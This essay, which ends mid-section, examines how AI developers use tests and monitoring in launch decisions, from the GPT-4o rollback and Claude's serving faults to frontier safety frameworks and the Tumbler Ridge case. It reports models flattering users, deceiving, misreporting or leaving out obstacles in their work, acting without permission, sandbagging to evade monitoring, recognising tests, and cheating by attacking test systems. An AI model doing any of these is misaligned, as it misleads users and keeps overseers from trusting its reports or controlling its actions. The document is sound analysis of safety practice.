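The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults.

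OpenAI doesn't say what result led to Sunday's decision to roll back, and it may not have set a threshold in advance. The decision was still quick, partly because engineers could restore the previous version, which was known to work, without finding out which of the combined changes had caused the problem. But a rollback can't undo what users have already done on the model's advice, so releases still need testing beforehand.

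It is less clear why problems that the A/B test missed became obvious within days. OpenAI wrote that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up rates only one answer, but a compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them when repeated. A full release also brings in written complaints, which can describe faults that rating buttons can't.

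### Which results may block a launch

A launch-blocking test is one whose result can stop a release. Before April 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests mostly concerned malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (stating invented facts as true), but mainly to track progress, so those results were unlikely to change a launch decision, however informative they were.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

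- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a launch. Indirect measures or testers' impressions are enough, even if the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

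The promise on blocking is the most important because it means existing test results can change a decision. But OpenAI did not say how bad a result would have to be, or who would approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Staff who want to launch could still argue that a worrying result is not bad enough.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has kept parts of these promises. The table of contents of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken. No heading in the chapters on safety, health or alignment mentions sycophancy, although a test for it could be part of another section. A published test also doesn't prove that a bad result would stop a release. OpenAI did stop a release later that month, which is better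 evidence.

### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of that model. The company said it did so because the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

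Most of the detail comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that relies partly on Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Citing the newspaper, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and misreported its own actions in some tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. In the statements these outlets quote, OpenAI does not confirm how often any of this happened.

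However, Jain told the newspaper that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The two results may have a common cause, since a model that has learned to keep working through obstacles may also keep going when it should ask. As with the thumbs-up ratings, a developer who looked only at the measure that improved would have seen a reason to launch.

This time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question, and it acted on the results before any customer had the model. Waiting put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the model was due in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October, and Anthropic launched a competing model on the day the news broke. But OpenAI could still use its work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it planned to train the same base model further for later versions.

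The decision fits the promise of May 2025, but OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 back without it. The company was under heavy scrutiny after a series of security incidents with its agents, and had paused training of its most capable models after one that involved a model other than GPT-6.1.

A test result also depends on how testers measure the behaviour. OpenAI had described the original GPT-6 Astra as better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, Mint reports. Both findings can be right if the tests put the models in different situations. A launch rule that refers only to "scope" would let staff choose which finding counts.

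### What the next release showed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. According to the safety document, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2's alignment results were mostly similar to those of the original GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers this problem.

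OpenAI had given two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, one of which was that the model reported its work poorly. The new model may do this less often than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have decided the problem was acceptable once the model stayed within its scope. To tell which explanation is right, we would need GPT-6.1's result on the same test and the limit OpenAI applied. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the regression, as it had promised to do with known limitations, but it did not let the result block the launch.

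The document also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that if models increasingly recognise tests, similar scores from one version to the next mean that the developer is losing ground. This holds only if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In that case, a good score, like the good A/B result for GPT-4o, would appear whether or not the model was safe. But a model could also recognise a test and behave as it would elsewhere, so developers need to measure the difference in behaviour instead of assuming it.

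Developers who build products with the model now share responsibility for keeping it within scope, because their instructions affect when it acts without confirmation. OpenAI warns in its guide for developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may stop and wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The guide suggests telling the model to proceed on reasonable, reversible assumptions but check before doing anything irreversible.

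### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, some of Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

| Fault | Started | Fixed or reversed | Models | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | From September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
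| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | No share published |
| Wrong choice of next word | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No share published |

The servers in the first row were set up for an upcoming feature that would let Claude read much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more ordinary requests to them, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

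The corrupted output came from a faulty setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random from the more probable ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token was sometimes missing from that group, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable.

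In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were switched on.

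### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures and spot checks, and tried them on a small group of users first. It says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a coding agent writes a line with a stray character and then corrects it, a test that checks only the finished program still passes.

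A fault that affects few requests is also very hard to see in an average. Suppose Claude completes 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. These two rates are invented, but the shares of misrouted requests below are Anthropic's. The last column gives the number of tasks each side of the comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

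| Comparison | Success rates | Test tasks needed on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All requests, before and after 0.8% go astray | 80% and 79.84% | Nearly 1 million |
| All requests, before and after 16% go astray | 80% and 76.8% | About 2,600 |
| Right servers against wrong servers | 80% and 60% | About 80 |

Comparing the servers directly needs about 80 tasks on each because the good requests no longer dilute the bad ones. It also shows the engineers where the fault is, which an overall average can't do at any sample size.

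Quality tests could have detected this fault only if they passed through the same routing as customers' requests, however many tests were run. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, to catch errors of this kind. Counting the short requests that arrived at the long-input servers may have been a simpler way to detect this fault, since nobody would have had to judge an answer.

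### From complaint to cause

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month there were enough complaints to start an investigation. But the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like a random decline in quality.

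The routing error made this worse because it was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. One user could therefore keep getting bad responses while a colleague with the same task saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a fault.

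A signal can prove that something is wrong and still not help anyone choose a repair. Suppose engineers suspect three recent changes equally. Reversing any of them costs 1, in whatever unit the company uses, and reversing the faulty one brings a benefit of 2. For one change picked at random, the expected gain is:

1/3 × 2 − 1 = −0.33

Reversing all three changes is even worse, with an expected gain of 2 − 3 = −1, so the best action is to keep investigating. Another thousand messages saying that Claude "got worse" would not alter this, because they would make it more certain that there is a fault without making any one cause more likely. A single specific complaint can be more useful for the decision than a thousand general ones. If a report of Thai characters in an English answer raises the probability of one cause to 90%, the expected gain from reversing that change becomes 0.9 × 2 − 1 =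 0.8.

The dates fit this, although three faults are too few to prove much. Anthropic took eight days to reverse the setting that caused the stray characters, and 30 days to fix the routing error, which left no such trace in the answers. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers did not at first connect them with that day's change in routing, which seemed routine. Reversing the change would have reduced the number of misrouted requests, but the error from August 5 would have remained.

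The faults at Anthropic came from separate changes made weeks apart, on several kinds of hardware, so no single earlier version would have been the obvious one to return to. OpenAI did not have this difficulty in either of its cases. Rolling back GPT-4o removed every change in the update at once, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra kept all of its faults from reaching customers.

To isolate the bug in the shortcut, engineers wrote a small program that produced wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. The difference ruled out a mistake in the program's logic and suggested that the fault was in the software that translates the program for the TPU.

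Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 or find its cause, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation after finding that this no longer slowed the system much.

Anthropic seems to have decided too early that the problem was over. On September 9, the blogger Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which the company called two of the faults resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025) that one of them also affected Opus 3. The earlier notice had said the routing error ended on September 4, but Anthropic later said the fix had reached all of its own platform by September 16.

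The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. It also promised tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening their privacy.

### Choosing what to monitor

A company that wants to avoid such failures can buy or build many kinds of monitor, but there is little public evidence on which of them work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from outside academic publishing. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation of it, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in a live product. The evidence was thinnest for generative AI, which both companies sell, and much of that evidence consists of vendors'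 claims.

Companies may test their monitors and keep the results private, so a tool with no published evaluation may still be useful. But a buyer can't tell from a vendor's page whether the tool's alarms have ever led to a successful repair.

The review also helps explain why faults like Anthropic's are hard to trace. Naveed and colleagues divide a working AI system into layers, from data preparation through the model and the servers to the business that uses the answers. A fault in one layer can show up only in another. For example, a routing error on the servers can look to users like a less capable model. Most monitoring focuses on the step where the model produces its output, and none of the 94 sources covered the whole system.

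Software already does much of the observing, detecting and reporting, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. The review calls for more research on how to correct a problem once a monitor has found it, and on whether indirect measures track what they are supposed to, which GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings did poorly.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest starting from the decision and working back to the measurements. Before choosing any test, an organisation would ask the people involved what matters to them and write a brief. The brief would list upcoming decisions, such as whether to go ahead after a pilot, the evidence each one needs, and whether that evidence can come from the model's outputs alone or requires watching people use it.

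Holmes and colleagues give the example of a rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, which becomes a measurable question about productivity. Holmes and colleagues warn against crediting or blaming the model for effects of its surroundings. Recruiters under time pressure may pick whoever is ranked first, so a change in who gets hired may reflect their workload as much as the quality of the ranking.

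For the GPT-4o update, a brief of this kind might have listed flattery as a reason not to launch. OpenAI would then have needed a direct test, such as asking the model the same question as users with opposite opinions and counting how often its answer followed the user's opinion. The brief could also have set in advance how much weight to give the testers' unease against a good A/B result. OpenAI considered this only once it had both and the update was ready to launch.

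## Capability tests tied in advance to safeguards

When OpenAI weighed its testers' unease about GPT-4o against a good A/B result, it had no rule for choosing between them. For a few abilities that could contribute to mass deaths, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, AI developers have tried to set such rules before testing. They name a dangerous ability, choose tests for it, set the level at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough, and state which safeguards a model above that level needs. The level is called a capability threshold, and the document that contains the rules is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

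The rules are if-then commitments. If a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay the model until they are ready. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, the company trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 adds protection against persistent misuse and against skilled thieves who don't work for a government.

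### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One convincing demonstration, such as a working attack on a well-protected web browser, can show that a model has an ability. A failure proves less, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. To rule out an ability, a developer needs a test that nearly every model with the ability would pass, so that failure is strong evidence that the ability is missing.

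Easy tests can rule out a dangerous capability well as long as models fail them. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses presumably can't guide someone through making one. Once models can answer those questions, passing the test doesn't show whether they could guide someone.

In an invented example, 10% of new models have a dangerous ability, and 98% of those pass a quiz. Safeguards cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous, so they are worth using when the chance of danger is above 2%. Without the quiz, the developer should apply safeguards to every model, because 10% is above that threshold.

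| Generation | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass | Decision value of the quiz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10% | 0.2% | 52% | 0.71 |
| Later | 95% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 0 |

In the early generation, 81% of models fail, and the developer can safely release those without the extra safeguards. This cuts the average cost per model from 1 to 0.29. In the later generation, a pass barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous. Even a fail leaves that probability above 2%, because harmless models are now only 2.5 times as likely to fail as dangerous ones, down from 45 times. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards whatever the result, so the quiz no longer has any decision value.

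According to Anthropic (2026), its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk is low. The passes don't show that the risk is high either, and the company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

More realistic tests could help. Wei's *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* describes a ladder that RAND, a US think tank, uses to compare tests. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by open-ended questions and long tasks with many steps. Experiments that measure how much better people do with an AI model's help than without it are at the top. Each rung is closer to the real danger and needs more money, time and expertise. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of the top kind, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

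Ruling out an ability also assumes that the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, while a working attack is still equally strong evidence that it has one. The finding doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary use.

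### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic's rule in 2025 took account of this difficulty. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. Inconclusive test results were therefore enough to require stronger safeguards.

Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold, but it could no longer rule it out, so it launched the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, including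 tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it differed in kind from any model they had tried.

The same round of tests covered a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold. The tests therefore showed which model needed the new safeguards, even though they could not establish whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers. They block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. They target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get around a model's defences and could help someone through a long project. Anthropic also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. Because the weights are a very large file, copying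 them out under this limit would take a long time, giving security staff a chance to notice.

The safeguards required a moderate amount of extra computing and mistakenly blocked some legitimate questions, though Anthropic could exempt organisations it had vetted. These drawbacks were small enough, compared with a possible catastrophe, that even a very low probability of Opus 4 having reached the capability threshold would justify the safeguards. They probably made sense even if Opus 4 was more likely than not to be below that threshold. They were also reversible, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

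Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready in time for Claude Opus 4 because it started early. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed some improvement on biological tasks, the company decided to prepare the safeguards for its next top model without waiting for that model's results. A developer that began building classifiers only after seeing Opus 4's scores would have had to either delay the launch for a long time or launch without them.

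The rule for the next level, ASL-4, was less complete. Anthropic said that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, but its policy did not publicly define that level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define it by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic did have higher capability thresholds by then, including one for helping state weapons programmes, but outsiders could see little of what safeguards it would require if a model reached them.

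### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI also applies safeguards as a precaution. Its framework has two capability thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. A month later it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, High in biology. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no conclusive evidence that either model had reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards for High models to both. As with ASL-3, this presumably meant extra monitoring and the refusal of some harmless requests.

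The Critical threshold was first used with GPT-6 Astra. A model meets it in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Confirmation came 25 days later, after OpenAI had already changed how it handled the model because of an uncertain result.

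OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data contained some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

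These attacks are strong evidence because they worked. But the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to judge that success on these two would extend to others. That judgment seems reasonable, and overestimating the model's capability would do far less harm than underestimating it.

The Critical rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back its largest training run until August 28, although some of the delay followed a separate security incident involving other models. It released Astra on September 3, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever customers used it with tools, which it says comes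 at "significant compute cost".

The safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software stops.

The framework is much less exact about when safeguards are good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not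 refuse may matter little, since there are other safeguards besides refusals, or a great deal if a skilled attacker can reliably find such requests.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In both companies' decisions, the safeguards were affordable and mostly ready. The decision is harder when a model crosses a threshold and its developer can't provide adequate safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to stop in that case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. The original version described a need to "temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

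Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone. It keeps a few commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
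| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

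A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. The table omits the case where competitors are close behind and at least one of them has weak safeguards. This may well be the most likely case, and the one where the old pledge would have disadvantaged Anthropic most. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in the table applies, so a commitment to delay that requires clear evidence about other companies' unreleased models may rarely take effect.

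Anthropic's first reason is the zone of ambiguity. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results made a weak case. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have set requirements for the higher levels that it could easily meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

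The company also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. On this argument, the pause would have a negative intervention advantage, in the sense used earlier for software agents. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

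Many critics regard the change as a broken promise. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said he had never believed in the policy, though a commenter on the post asked where he had said so beforehand.

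Part of the argument is over what Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replying to the piece quotes an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both have a point, since the text did allow Anthropic to drop the pledge, but a reader could easily have thought the pledge was meant for exactly the competitive conditions in which Anthropic dropped it.

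Judging a pause only when it comes due also ignores the pledge's earlier effects. Anthropic says its old policy pushed its staff to develop the ASL-3 classifiers and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. A pledge to pause can have such effects even if the pause itself would achieve little, as long as people believe the pledge. Anthropic gave up one pledge when it became burdensome, so it will find it harder to make the next one credible.

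In the new policy, Anthropic tries to keep some of that pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal jailbreak-finding method that matched all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on October 6, nearly three months early. A dated, measurable goal can evidently get work done, but it doesn't specify what happens to a model if the work is late.

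### The threshold for automated AI research

The most difficult threshold concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, which could bring all the other dangers closer. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its two thresholds in this area, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

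Anthropic didn't want to rely on that judgment alone. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, because a clear gain in capability is easier to observe. The evidence for Opus 4.6 was too weak to settle what the model could do, but it was enough to show that the model was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so a report was due.

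Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. An April update clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not just doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ widely because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to train a model.

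In a prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. A prospectus is partly marketing, as the briefing notes, and a company selling shares has a reason to describe its technology as powerful, but admitting that it noticed late is less flattering.

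A week later Anthropic published two judgments about the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended prospectus on November 10, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the first judgment is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

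The second judgment therefore rested on a forecast rather than a test result from any one model. That is defensible for a threshold about speed, especially if waiting for proof had already made the company late once, but it is hard for outsiders to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding supports the claim of rapid acceleration, but the threshold uses an older baseline and counts only the part of the speed-up due to AI. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report to avoid helping others go faster.

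It is less clear what the determination required Anthropic to do. Version 3.0 requires a full external review of the company's risk report if a model is highly capable and the public copy of the report is heavily redacted. A determination about future models might not trigger even that review, and a delay is mandatory only in the first two situations in the table above.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company would start training its next model in January instead of November and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that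 the company had raised the standards it must meet before training.

Supporters of version 3.0 can point out that Anthropic paused without a pledge that obliged it to. Critics can answer that the company is equally free to end the pause. Many people were not reassured by Anthropic's conduct that autumn. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that critics issued a statement about the company's risk-taking on November 18, the day before it sold shares to the public, and that the statement has since gained more than 1,000 signatures.

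### What safety tests are for

These arguments stem from a disagreement over whether a safety test needs an agreed action at all. People who think it does can point to ASL-3, where a written rule led to safeguards being built before anyone knew whether a model needed them. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made this case early, arguing that even preliminary policies create urgency and raise the chance of a pause, though voluntary ones can't replace regulation.

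A threshold set in advance also guards against gradual drift. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks like the moment to stop, even when the total increase is large. Wei makes this point about policymakers, who may have a minute to read a result and need to know what they can do about it. He recommends testing abilities that would prompt them to act and linking each result to a risk threshold and to an existing power, such as export controls. Written commitments also let outsiders see when a company retreats from them. Critics could hold Anthropic to its pledge in 2026 because the company had published it in 2023.

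One argument for measuring without a preset action is that a single threshold reveals little. A test with one pass mark is informative only when models are near that mark, whereas a score that keeps rising over several model generations shows how fast an ability is growing. These scores can support forecasts and decisions that nobody had thought of when the measurements began. METR's study of Anthropic's pace did not require a response, but it gave the public an outside view of something only the company could otherwise see.

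Attaching heavy consequences to a result can also make the measurement less reliable. If declaring a threshold crossed would stop a company's main product, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to call them inconclusive. Anthropic may have found it easier to announce in November that it had met its research threshold because the announcement required it to do so little. A test chosen because it will alarm policymakers may also not be the best measure of the danger. Wei accepts that his approach can favour abilities that are not the most worrying in isolation.

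A measurement can improve a decision even if no one has committed in writing to act on it. The disagreement is over whether people will act on a result when doing so is expensive and they have not promised to. The record is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without having published a numerical limit, and Anthropic delayed its next model without a binding pledge, but each company alone decided how much caution was enough.

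Safeguards with a long lead time need both kinds of test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes six months to build. Work must then begin when the ability is at about 35% of the threshold, long before a pass-or-fail test would show anything. Only a series of measurements can show when the ability reaches that level, and the developer must have decided in advance to start building the safeguard then.

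## A flagged account and the decision not to call the police

AI developers also set thresholds for acting on what individual users do. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After staff reviewed the account, OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people and then herself.

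Casualty counts differ mainly in whom they include. The shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. Counts of nine dead include the shooter, and counts of six children killed include her 11-year-old half-brother. Early reports listed 25 people injured, and later reports listed 27, including two with gunshot wounds.

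### What is established and what is alleged

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy writes that staff considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement (O'Leary, 2026). They found a violation, but no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. That threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

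It is less certain what the reviewers recommended. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). People suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's leaders then declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". No court has ruled on these claims.

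If the allegations are true, some people at OpenAI wanted to act on the signal and leaders stopped them. If they are false, staff may have applied the rule correctly, in which case any fault was in the rule. More training for reviewers would not fix either problem.

### One signal, two thresholds

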